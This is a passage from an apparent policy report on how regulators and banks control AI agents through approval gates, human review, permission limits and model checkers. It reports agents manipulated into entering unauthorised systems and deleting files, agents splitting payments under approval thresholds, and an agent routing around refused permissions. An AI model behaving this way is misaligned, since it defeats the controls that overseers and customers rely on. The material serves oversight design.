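| Software blocks payments above a limit that a statistical fraud model sets | Model: yes; comparison: probably not | The model produces an estimate, and the block is a fixed rule |

The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering. In the phone wholesaler's case, the new guidance could cover a statistical model that raised the alert, but not the agent that closed it.

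Leaving gates out of model validation requirements lets a bank add a rule that blocks large refunds without first spending months validating it like a credit model. But even a simple rule can work badly. The gate in the airline experiment produced mostly false blocks, and a bank that never tests its gates might not notice a similar problem.

The UK's PRA, by contrast, advises banks to consider applying the relevant parts of its 2023 model risk management principles to complex deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions, even if those rules are not models. A bank would therefore have a reason to test an elaborate set of coded lending limits, though perhaps not a single cap.

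Even where the US guidance applies, it isn't enforceable. According to the OCC, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. The agencies also announced plans to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would invite comments from firms and the public and may lead to a rule, but it wouldn't oblige banks to do anything.

### The OCC's framework for agents

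The OCC addressed agents in the examiner framework it issued on 4 November 2026. The title, *Super Intelligence*, is a recent executive order's term for what US law previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC groups 16 components into six "pillars". The table shows how an examiner might apply them to a hypothetical agent that refunds overdraft fees.

| Pillar | Subject | Example for the refund agent |
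|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | It may refund fees of up to $100 but may not change credit limits |
| Risk | The consequences of a bad output | It could refund thousands of fees that customers owe |
| Control | Ways to prevent harmful or unauthorised actions | An employee approves any refund above $100 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and answers for it | A named manager receives the total refunded each day |
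| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Staff can switch off the agent and handle refunds themselves |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls work | Testers try to trick the agent into refunding $5,000 |

The bank could write the $100 limit into its payment software, where it would be an output gate, or only into the agent's instructions. An examiner could reasonably find the gate more convincing, especially if the testers tricked the agent. But none of the 16 components is mainly about coded output checks. The components under "control" include human involvement, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity.

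The component on human involvement distinguishes two arrangements. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), "human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that someone actively monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A person watching completed refunds on a screen would count as "on the loop" only if they could stop the agent in time to make a difference. The right level of involvement depends on factors such as the consequences of a mistake, whether the bank can reverse it, and how many outputs the agent produces.

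The OCC uses the same approach to sort agents into four illustrative risk tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4, the lowest, is for uses that a person controls and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for agents that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or the bank's finances. The refund agent might move to a higher-risk tier if the bank stopped requiring approval for large refunds, even if the model and its error rate stayed the same.

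Grading agents by consequence helps a bank decide where a gate would be most valuable, but not whether one is possible. For example, wrongly closing a money-laundering alert can have very serious consequences, but a coded rule cannot test whether an alert should be closed.

Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework does not set supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The OCC phrases even its main principle as a possibility, writing that a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it.

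The framework may still affect what banks do. Jones Day expect examiners to refer to it when they assess a bank's use of AI under existing standards. Suppose an agent wrongly releases $3 million of payments that the bank's fraud software had held. An examiner could not cite the bank for failing to follow the framework, but could criticise the bank for poor control of operational risk and would use the framework to help decide what to ask about the agent. A bank that expects those questions has a reason to prepare answers, and a gate with a clear record of what it blocked is fairly easy to explain.

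### The FSB's draft and final report

The FSB revised its international guidance on agents between the June consultation and the final report of 15 October. The table compares the points most relevant to approval and control.

| Subject | June draft | October report |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Define actions that need human approval; for example, require approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value | Set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
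| Higher-risk uses | Match human oversight to risk, autonomy and other factors | More intensive human oversight is critical |
| Agents and staff | Adapt human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways |

A bank can easily turn the draft's example of a value threshold into a gate. If it sets the threshold at $10,000, its payment software can hold a transfer of $10,001 until one or two people approve it. The final report's risk-based triggers can cover outputs with no dollar value, such as a message that threatens a customer with legal action. But a trigger becomes an output gate only if software outside the agent's control checks whether it has been met. If the agent decides which messages are "high risk", it may misjudge both the message and whether it needs approval.

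The bank could get some of both by defining risk through recorded facts. Its messaging software might escalate every message to a customer who has missed two payments or has an open complaint. The software would stop many harmless messages and miss a threatening one to a customer with a clean record, but the agent could not avoid the rule by rewording a message.

#### Why "synthetic employees" was a poor comparison

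The FSB's draft suggested that firms treat agents as synthetic employees. This had some logic, because agents need something like an employee's job description, access rights and manager. The draft also advised firms to give each agent its own identifier so that they could trace its actions.

But many controls on employees depend on how people behave. An employee may heed a warning for fear of losing their job, or call a colleague about a strange instruction received by email. If a firm applied its staff controls to agents unchanged, the warnings could fail to deter them and the approvals could add little independent review.

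Agents can also change more abruptly than employees. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB notes in the final version that an agent's actions and capabilities may change when it receives new tools or prompts. If a bank gives its refund agent access to the loan system, a job description written for refunds no longer covers everything the agent can do. A limit in the payment software would still apply to its refunds, but the bank would need new limits for loans.

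DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case in the final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents. The testers found that they could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The test does not show how often agents in use behave this way, but it suggests that an agent's instructions are an unreliable way to enforce an important limit, since the manipulation worked on the agent itself.

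#### How much detail regulators should prescribe

The FSB's recommendations remain voluntary. In the June draft, the FSB called them a "menu" and did not intend to create an international standard, prescribe one approach or influence firms' choice of technology. It also favoured proportionality, so a small insurer that uses AI to sort its post could adopt fewer of the practices than a global bank whose agents make payments. DIGIT reports that the final version takes the same position.

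Large firms had little reason to resist such a flexible document. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and securities firms, welcomed the consultation in its response of 21 July (GFMA, 2026).

The case against prescriptive rules is that agents change quickly and firms differ widely. A rule that required human approval for every refund above $100 might suit a small bank but overwhelm a large one. If agents became more reliable before the rule was updated, staff might still spend their days approving correct refunds. US agencies similarly warn in the model risk guidance that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another.

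This argument is stronger against fixed limits than against requiring a gate. The SEC lets each broker choose its own credit threshold, so its rule has survived large changes in trading technology. A regulator could similarly require a coded limit on refunds without specifying an amount such as $100. Work such as closing alerts is harder to regulate this way, because a regulator would struggle to name a limit that tests the right thing.

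Firms can also face growing pressure to follow voluntary guidance. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), written about the draft, Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. A bank that operates in ten countries may prefer to follow one widely recognised list rather than wait to see what each supervisor requires.

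### Singapore, Hong Kong and the UK

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that explicitly include agents. The proposal covers inventories of AI systems, risk assessments and controls such as human oversight. Guidelines in Singapore do not have the force of law, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when assessing the firm's risks. The proposed guidelines are separate from the country's industry framework for agents.

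Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission has been more specific about judgement outputs. Its November 2024 circular on generative language models classed investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk uses. A complete gate is hard to build for such outputs, and the commission expects firms to have a person check their factual accuracy before they reach the user. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, gave similar guidance in August 2024, telling banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers.

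Both Hong Kong circulars are easier to apply to a chatbot that answers questions than to an agent that takes 20 steps. If an agent researched a bond, compared it with the client's holdings and drafted a recommendation, the person checking the recommendation would see the final text. They might confirm the bond's interest rate and credit rating but not notice that the agent had left half of the client's holdings out of the comparison.

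In the UK, the FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. Those rules include the Consumer Duty and a regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable for their areas of the business. A manager who could face a penalty for an agent's mistakes has a strong reason to want reliable controls, but can decide that human review or close monitoring is enough.

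The FSB notes in its draft that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, has also published guidance on AI. IOSCO's recommendations bind a broker or fund manager only when a national regulator adopts them as rules.

### The mandates compared

Outside trading, some sanctions and payment rules come closest to requiring an output gate. But New York allows its sanctions filter to be manual, and the EU's name check on euro transfers only warns the customer. The other main texts mostly require or recommend human involvement, and several require neither that nor a coded check.

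| Text | Status | Coded check before effect | Role for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Binding | Required for every order | Chief executive certifies the controls each year |
| UK Consumer Duty | Binding on outcomes | Not required | Firm decides |
| US credit-refusal notices (Regulation B) | Binding on process | Not required | None required |
| FINRA rules on communications | Binding on process | Not required | A principal approves most messages to more than 25 retail investors before use |
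| GDPR Article 22 | Binding on process | Not required | Reconsiders certain automated decisions if the customer asks |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring and life and health insurance | Binding on process from 2 December 2027 | Not required | Oversees the system and can override or stop it |
| US model risk guidance | Not enforceable | Not required; excludes most simple gates | None specified for agents, which it excludes |
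| OCC framework for examiners | Not enforceable | Not required; a bank may choose one | Depends on the consequences and the agent's autonomy |
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | Not required; approval triggers could be coded | Approves outputs that meet the firm's triggers |
| Hong Kong securities regulator's circular | Regulator's expectation | Not required | Checks facts in investment advice before it reaches the user |

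## Human approval of agent outputs

Outside trading, regulators prefer human involvement, which makes sense for outputs that require judgement because people can notice problems that no rule covers. But people have approved some very large, simple errors, and experiments on people who review AI advice give mixed results.

### Four ways to involve a person

A bank can have a person oversee an agent in several ways. The last column of the table shows a typical division of responsibility among staff. In every case, the bank remains responsible to its customers and regulators.

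| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | When the output takes effect | Who is accountable inside the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Each proposed output, ideally with the evidence for it | After the reviewer accepts it | The reviewer |
| Maker-checker | A transaction that someone else prepared, often on the same screen | After the checker approves it | The maker for preparing it, the checker for releasing it |
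| Approval above a threshold | Only the outputs that meet the trigger | At once below the threshold, after approval above it | The manager who set the threshold, and the reviewer for anything above it |
| Supervision | A live feed, daily totals or alerts | At once, unless the supervisor stops it in time | The supervisor for intervening, the agent's owner for how it works |

In a maker-checker arrangement, an agent usually takes the maker's role and prepares the work. A bank can't discipline an agent for carelessness, so responsibility for that work passes to whoever runs the agent. The checker also can't rely on questioning the agent as they would a colleague, because its explanation may not reflect what caused its choice.

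Under supervision, outputs take effect without anyone approving them, so it is not human approval in the strict sense. It is better suited to tasks where the bank can undo a mistake, such as a $30 refund, than to wire transfers. The FSB's June draft includes a stricter option for payments, in which agents have no access to the payment system and a person carries out each transaction.

What the approval screen shows affects which problems a reviewer can catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four screen designs. The simplest omits the details of the request, while the most complete links the request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences. Suppose an agent opens a file of customer records, copies part of it into a spreadsheet and then asks to email the spreadsheet to a supplier. Each step may be acceptable alone, but together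 they leak customer data. A reviewer who sees only the email request can't tell that the data came from customer records.

### A fixed trigger for a variable decision

A coded approval trigger is deterministic, so an auditor can prove that every large payment was sent to a person for approval. The auditor cannot prove that each decision was correct, because the approval still depends on human judgment.

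*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to combine coded rules with human approval. The rules first block anything dangerous, then approve anything that carries little risk, and send the rest to a person. For an agent that refunds fees, a bank might block any refund to an account not in the customer's name and approve refunds of up to $100 for fees that appear in its own records. A person would decide the remaining cases. If the approval rule ran first, it could approve a $50 refund to a stranger's account because the amount is small.

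The framework sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. If the categories are too broad, people have to review many harmless actions, and if they are too narrow, the rules become hard to maintain.

An agent can also get around an approval threshold without breaking any rule. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte warn that several agents working together could learn to keep each step below the threshold, even if nobody told them to evade it. With a $10,000 threshold, agents could pay a $24,000 invoice in three parts of $8,000, and no person would review any of them. The bank could prevent this by applying the threshold to the total paid to each supplier over a week.

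### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early.

The trial court's 2021 opinion describes how the payment passed through a procedure that required three people. Citibank's loan software could not easily pay the interest alone, so staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full and tried to direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank.

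1. A contractor in India entered the transaction. To keep the principal in the bank, he had to fill in three fields, called "principal", "front" and "fund". He filled in only "principal".
2. A second contractor checked the entry. He also believed that one field was enough.
3. A senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, in the belief that the principal would go to the internal account.

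The software then warned that money would leave the bank, but didn't show the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning looked normal and the payment went ahead. Staff found the mistake in a routine review the next day.

By then the lenders had the money. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of fund managers kept more than $500 million. The trial court sided with the fund managers in February 2021, under a doctrine that can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. A federal appeals court overturned that judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). Law360's running record of the case, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), lists December 2022 settlements with all ten remaining lenders, more than two years after the payment.

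The three approvers shared the same wrong belief about the software, so each extra approval added very little protection. If each person missed one error in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only one error in a thousand. The bank needed a reviewer who would check something different, such as the total amount about to leave. A gate written in code could also have compared that total with the interest due. It would have found a difference of almost $900 million and blocked the payment, whatever the approvers believed about the fields.

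### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025) traces the error to the month before, when a sanctions screen wrongly stopped four payments, worth $280 in total, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they stayed stuck in its system.

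The technology team told a payments employee to enter the transactions by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second official assigned to check the entry also missed them, and the payment was cleared for processing at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after the credit reached the account, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later.

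No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its other controls would have stopped any from leaving. That is plausible, since $81 trillion was more than 30 times the bank's total assets. For the same reason, almost any coded limit on the amount field would have caught the error before the second official saw it. As in the 2022 basket trade, the software accepted an impossible amount and left a person to notice the error.

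Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year and 13 the year before. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no public count for the industry. Several former regulators and risk managers told Gandel and Franklin that misses of this size were unusual. There is also no count of the errors that Citigroup's checkers caught. The two cases therefore show that maker-checker can fail on an obvious error, but not how often it fails.

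In both cases, staff were using an unfamiliar workaround because the normal process could not handle the transaction. Checkers know what a routine payment looks like and are probably much worse at judging an unusual one. Banks may face the same problem with agents if they automate the routine cases and send people only the strange ones.

### Experiments on people who review AI advice

The best experiment on lending comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether human oversight would stop a biased AI system from producing biased decisions. The experiment involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, of whom 705 worked in banking and the rest in human resources.

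The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. They then trained two AI systems to predict who would repay well. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" system used them and favoured men and Germans.

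Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. Some bankers had no AI advice, while others had advice from either the fair system or the generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had, and that the generic system could lead them to discriminate. The bankers earned more if the applicant they chose repaid more.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the biased one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, in which a reviewer trusts a machine too much.

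The biased advice still changed the results. Participants somewhat favoured women without AI, did not favour them with the fair system, and discriminated against them with the generic system. Reviewers can therefore pass on an AI system's bias even if they often ignore its advice.

The experiment has some limits as evidence about agents. The bankers compared two applicants on six characteristics, whereas someone approving an agent's work usually reads one proposal with a persuasive explanation. The bankers also made only 12 decisions, so they had little time to grow tired or careless.

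Smaller studies suggest that people can tell good advice from bad to some extent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) tested 121 online participants on loan applications. They followed correct AI recommendations more often than incorrect ones, even without an explanation. However, the study was a pilot and did not require participants to have lending experience.

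Incorrect AI advice can lead people to make worse decisions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, experienced tutors who saw an incorrect AI label gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, and online participants 75.5% of the time. Some would have been wrong anyway, but a control group that saw no AI advice did significantly better on the same questions.

The most encouraging result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which people with AI help generally did better than either people or the AI system alone. Their task resembled compliance work. They checked whether cases met a list of requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers accepted some incorrect AI recommendations but caught most of them, and the benefit of the correct advice they accepted outweighed the harm from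 the incorrect advice.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of real criminal court decisions in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. Frequent agreement with a system is therefore weak evidence that it helps or harms decisions.

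Evidence on financial-crime investigation is much thinner. The closest field may be cyber and open-source investigation, where analysts also assemble a case from scattered records. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that work. The survey found only one directly relevant test, in which ten expert reviewers accepted deliberately falsified intelligence as often as genuine intelligence. Ten reviewers are too few to establish a reliable error rate, but the result is worrying for anyone who relies on investigators to catch a money launderer's forged invoices.

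### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose a bank's agents produce 2,000 outputs a day and reviewers spend three minutes on each. The reviews take 100 hours, a full day's work for about 14 people reviewing for seven hours each. If the number of outputs grows and the bank doesn't hire more reviewers, they have less time for each output.

| Outputs a day | Time per output with the same staff | Reviewers needed to keep three minutes each |
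|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | About 14 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 minutes | About 29 |
| 6,000 | 1 minute | About 43 |

At 6,000 outputs, each reviewer has to decide about 420 cases a day, or roughly one a minute. In that time, an investigator could read the agent's reason for closing the phone wholesaler's alert and confirm that 400 phones at $600 come to $240,000, which software could have checked. The investigator would not have time to look up what the phones usually sell for, which is the check that needed a person.

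Even three minutes is short for this kind of work. If a proper review of an alert took 20 minutes, 2,000 alerts would need about 95 people, and the bank would lose much of what it hoped to save. Goss and colleagues similarly argue that having a person at every step could defeat the purpose of using agents.

The bank could insist on three minutes per output and let a queue build up instead. With 6,000 outputs a day and capacity for 2,000, the queue would grow by 4,000 a day. After one working week, 20,000 outputs would be waiting, which would take the whole team two more weeks to review. That delay might be tolerable for internal reports, but not for customers whose payments are on hold.

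A coded trigger can reduce the number of outputs people review. If it sent one output in five to a person, 6,000 outputs would produce 1,200 reviews, and the same staff could spend five minutes on each. The other 4,800 would take effect unreviewed, so this works only if the trigger selects most of the wrong outputs. A dollar threshold may do that for payments, but probably not for closed alerts.

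### Judgement or routine assent

The main argument for human approval is that people can use context missing from the agent's instructions. An investigator might remember a similar invoice from another customer, or phone the wholesaler and find the answers evasive. In a case study of credit lending, the German research institute HIIG concludes that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

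Approval also gives the customer and the bank somebody who can answer for the decision, but a signature alone is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a standard called tracing, which requires a link between a system's behaviour and a person who understood it and could influence it. An employee who approves 420 cases a day may not have understood many of them.

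A reviewer must also be able to refuse. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, one person described refusing several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route. They couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. A bank's software should record each refusal and apply it to other attempts at the same result. Otherwise an agent whose $8,000 payment is refused could try again from a different account.

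Staff also need to feel free to refuse. In follow-up interviews, participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI system. The FSB's draft defines meaningful oversight by whether people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A manager who measures reviewers only by how fast they clear the queue gives them an incentive to approve.

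The opposing argument is that approval becomes a habit. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing their agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study suggests that people may repeatedly approve outputs because they need to keep moving rather than because they trust the agent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on computer files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a technical command rather than what would happen to the files. Because these are all reports of problems, they don't show how often approval prevented one.

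People also approve bad requests when they have few to review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people respond when an agent tries to do more than its task requires. Participants who had to approve actions as they came up let through 96 of 238 such attempts, or 40.3%. Each participant faced about seven attempts, too few for fatigue to be the likely explanation.

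Asking people less often did not solve the problem. Another group wrote permission rules in advance, and the software asked them only about the actions that those rules sent to them. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw. The groups did not see the same selection of actions, so this doesn't prove that the rules made people less careful. But in the first randomised sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than asking each time. This result supports human approval over rules that ordinary users write for themselves, but it is weaker evidence about rules that a bank's risk team has written and tested.

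### Ways to keep reviewers attentive

To counter routine approval, a bank can plant errors in the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss targets when the targets are rare, so planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. That evidence comes mostly from tasks in which people search images, so it may not apply to reading a loan memo.

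If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors in a month, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Reviewing 40 planted errors a day among 2,000 outputs would take about two hours, or 2% of total review time. The software must prevent a planted error from taking effect if someone approves it. The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real ones, because a reviewer who catches every missing digit may still accept a plausible invoice with an inflated price.

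The reviewer could also decide before seeing the agent's answer. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tests this order in a loan-approval experiment, where participants judge each application alone and then see the AI system's advice. *AI Knows Best?* offers some support for the approach, since its control group, which saw no AI advice, avoided many of the errors that wrong advice caused. But the reviewers of default judgments gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice, and a bank that hid the agent's answer completely would give up that gain.

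Reviewers who decide before seeing the agent's answer may not benefit much from seeing it afterwards, because people tend to stick with their first decision. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Deciding first also takes about as long as doing the work without an agent, so a bank could reserve it for a random sample of cases or for outputs that could do serious harm.

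A cheaper method is to make the reviewer answer a question before approving. The type of question seems to matter. In an experiment on AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people missed errors least often when a prompt drew attention to assumptions, and most often when it asked "what if" questions. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small. Giving reviewers more to read may not help. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the AI system's predictions.

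Banks can also measure how often each reviewer rejects an output. The FSB's draft suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. Both reviewers in this invented example reject 1% of outputs.

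| Per 1,000 outputs | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 50 |
| Share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches | 100% | 20% |
| Rejections | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 0 | 40 |

The bank could tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors, because the careful one would catch nearly all of them and the careless one about a fifth. It could then estimate the agent's error rate by dividing the reviewer's rejection rate by the catch rate. For the careless reviewer, 1% divided by 20% gives 5%. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and that the reviewer rarely rejects a correct output. The second assumption will fail if managers set a target for rejections, because the easiest way to meet it is to reject outputs at random.

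## Permission limits, model-based checkers, sample review and logs

Human reviewers can't read everything agents produce. Banks and insurers can also limit what an agent can access, have another model check its outputs, review a sample of them, and log its steps.

| Control | What it acts on | Before or after the output takes effect | Same result every time? | Main errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
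| Permission limit | The agent's access to data, tools, accounts and money | Before | Yes, if fixed rules outside the agent enforce it | Wrong actions within the agent's permissions |
| Model-based checker | The output, and sometimes its sources | Before, if the checker's result can stop the output | Not always | Errors that both models make, and false sources |
| Sample review | A fraction of finished outputs | After | No, because people judge the cases | Most individual errors |
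| Logs and monitoring | The agent's steps and running totals | After, though an alert can stop later outputs | Fixed alerts, yes; people's reading of the logs, no | Errors that look like normal activity |

### Permission limits

Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle small home insurance claims. The insurer gives the agent its own identity. If the agent used an employee's login, it would have all of that employee's access, and the insurer couldn't shut it out without locking out the employee too. The agent can read a customer's policy but not change it. Its tools let it search claims and make payments, but not edit a customer's bank details. The payment system rejects any payment above $2,000, and the agent's access to a customer's file expires when the claim closes.

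The FSB's June draft recommends giving agents only the access they need for their tasks, a principle known as least privilege. The principle also applies to sub-agents, which carry out parts of a task for another agent. Otherwise, the claims agent could get around its limits by having a sub-agent with wider access change the bank details.

Permission limits cap the damage an agent can do, even through mistakes that nobody predicted. They have to cover the total paid out as well as each payment, because 500 wrong payments of $2,000 would cost $1 million. If the insurer also sets a daily limit of $20,000, the agent can't pay out more than that in a day, however badly it malfunctions.

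But the limits don't test whether a payment is correct. If a customer claims $1,800 for a flooded kitchen and the policy excludes floods, the agent can pay the claim without exceeding any limit. The $2,000 ceiling is also a simple output gate, since the payment system checks each payment against it, but that check doesn't involve the policy. Similarly, an agent with read-only access can still misread a policy or look through far more customer files than its task requires.

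IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy's guide to managing agent risks, recommends assessing each tool separately. A bank would ask how much harm the tool could do, whether anyone could undo its actions, whether the system enforces limits on access to it, and whether the logs record enough detail to investigate its use.

The FSB describes access systems that grant or revoke permissions in real time, based on factors such as location and recent behaviour. Such a system could cut off an agent that suddenly starts opening hundreds of files. But if an AI model decides what counts as suspicious, the limit is no longer fully repeatable.

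### How a checker turns a score into a decision

When an agent writes a letter explaining a refused claim, a second model can check it against a written policy, whereas a permission limit can't assess the letter. The insurer first turns the policy into a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. It might give up to 40 points for citing the correct exclusion, 30 for responding to everything the customer raised and 30 for explaining how to appeal. The checker receives the letter, the claim file and the rubric, and returns a score out of 100. Ordinary software then sends letters that score at least 80, passes those between 60 and 79 to a person, and blocks the rest.

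The software applies the thresholds consistently, but the checker may score the same letter 78 on one run and 82 on the next. This creates a risk if the agent can resubmit a rejected letter. If a wrong letter has a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing within three attempts is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). As with resubmitted loan applications, the insurer could require a substantive change before a new attempt and send repeated failures to a person.

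In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience of testing AI systems for financial institutions to warn that checkers can favour long answers, a friendly tone and confident references, even invented ones. Scores also differ between models, so one checker's 4 out of 5 might correspond to another's 2. The insurer's threshold of 80 therefore makes sense only for the model, prompt and rubric that the insurer tested. The researchers recommend comparing scores with examples rated by human experts.

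### Missed errors and false blocks

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) is one of the clearest tests of model-based checkers in finance. Panda took financial statements from 43 large US companies and created altered versions, each with one wrong number. Language models then had to decide whether the numbers in each of 105 sets of statements, 43 correct and 62 altered, were consistent.

In nine of the 14 complete test runs, the model reported errors in 95–100% of the correct statements. A bank that used one of these models as a gate would block almost every statement. One model raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 43 correct statements, so its true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent. The table compares that model with coded rules, which Panda tested on a larger set of altered statements.

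| Checker | Errors caught | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best-calibrated language model, original test | 100% | 0% |
| Same model, rounded numbers | 79% | 0% |
| 15 coded rules | 52.8% | 0% |
| 30 coded rules | 100% | 100% |

The model got a perfect result in the original test partly because some of the altered numbers were easy to spot. They had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the numbers, the model missed 13 of the 62 errors.

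Adding coded rules caught more errors but also produced more false blocks. One added rule required spending on buildings and equipment to equal all the cash a company used for investment. Correct statements failed this rule because companies also use cash to buy other businesses and securities. The language models may have made similar assumptions, since their prompt included a checklist of simplified accounting relationships. Panda cautions that a different prompt could change the results.

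Checkers that specialise in financial claims and compare them with source documents seem to do better. *FinGround* (2026) tested a small model that checks each claim in an answer separately. The model caught 90.2% of the false claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were false. Five general-purpose checkers caught between 73.8% and 79.3%. Checkers without financial training struggled with ratios and profit margins even when they had the right passage, because they reasoned incorrectly about it. Cautious words such as "approximately" accounted for 52% of the false alarms.

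Even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the wrong outputs and flags 5% of the correct ones will flag 45 wrong outputs and about 498 correct ones, so about 8% of the flagged outputs will be wrong. Having people review those 543 outputs takes far less work than reviewing all 10,000, but blocking them automatically would stop about 498 correct outputs to catch 45 errors.

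Advice and commentary may have no definite right answer, so researchers often measure how closely a checker agrees with people. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people each judged ten examples per task. Five worked in finance, and the others had experience with investments or funds. The language-model judges agreed with them on which personalised financial advice was better 78.7% of the time (50% by chance), and on which of several market commentaries was best 52.7% of the time (20% by chance). These results suggest that the judges share some human preferences, but they don't show that the preferred advice is suitable for the customer.

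A high agreement figure can also measure agreement among human reviewers rather than the checker's accuracy. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), three finance professionals reviewed a sample of a financial benchmark's outputs. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.64 to 0.84, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study treats this as validation of its language-model judges, but the experts would also agree perfectly if they all thought a judge was wrong.

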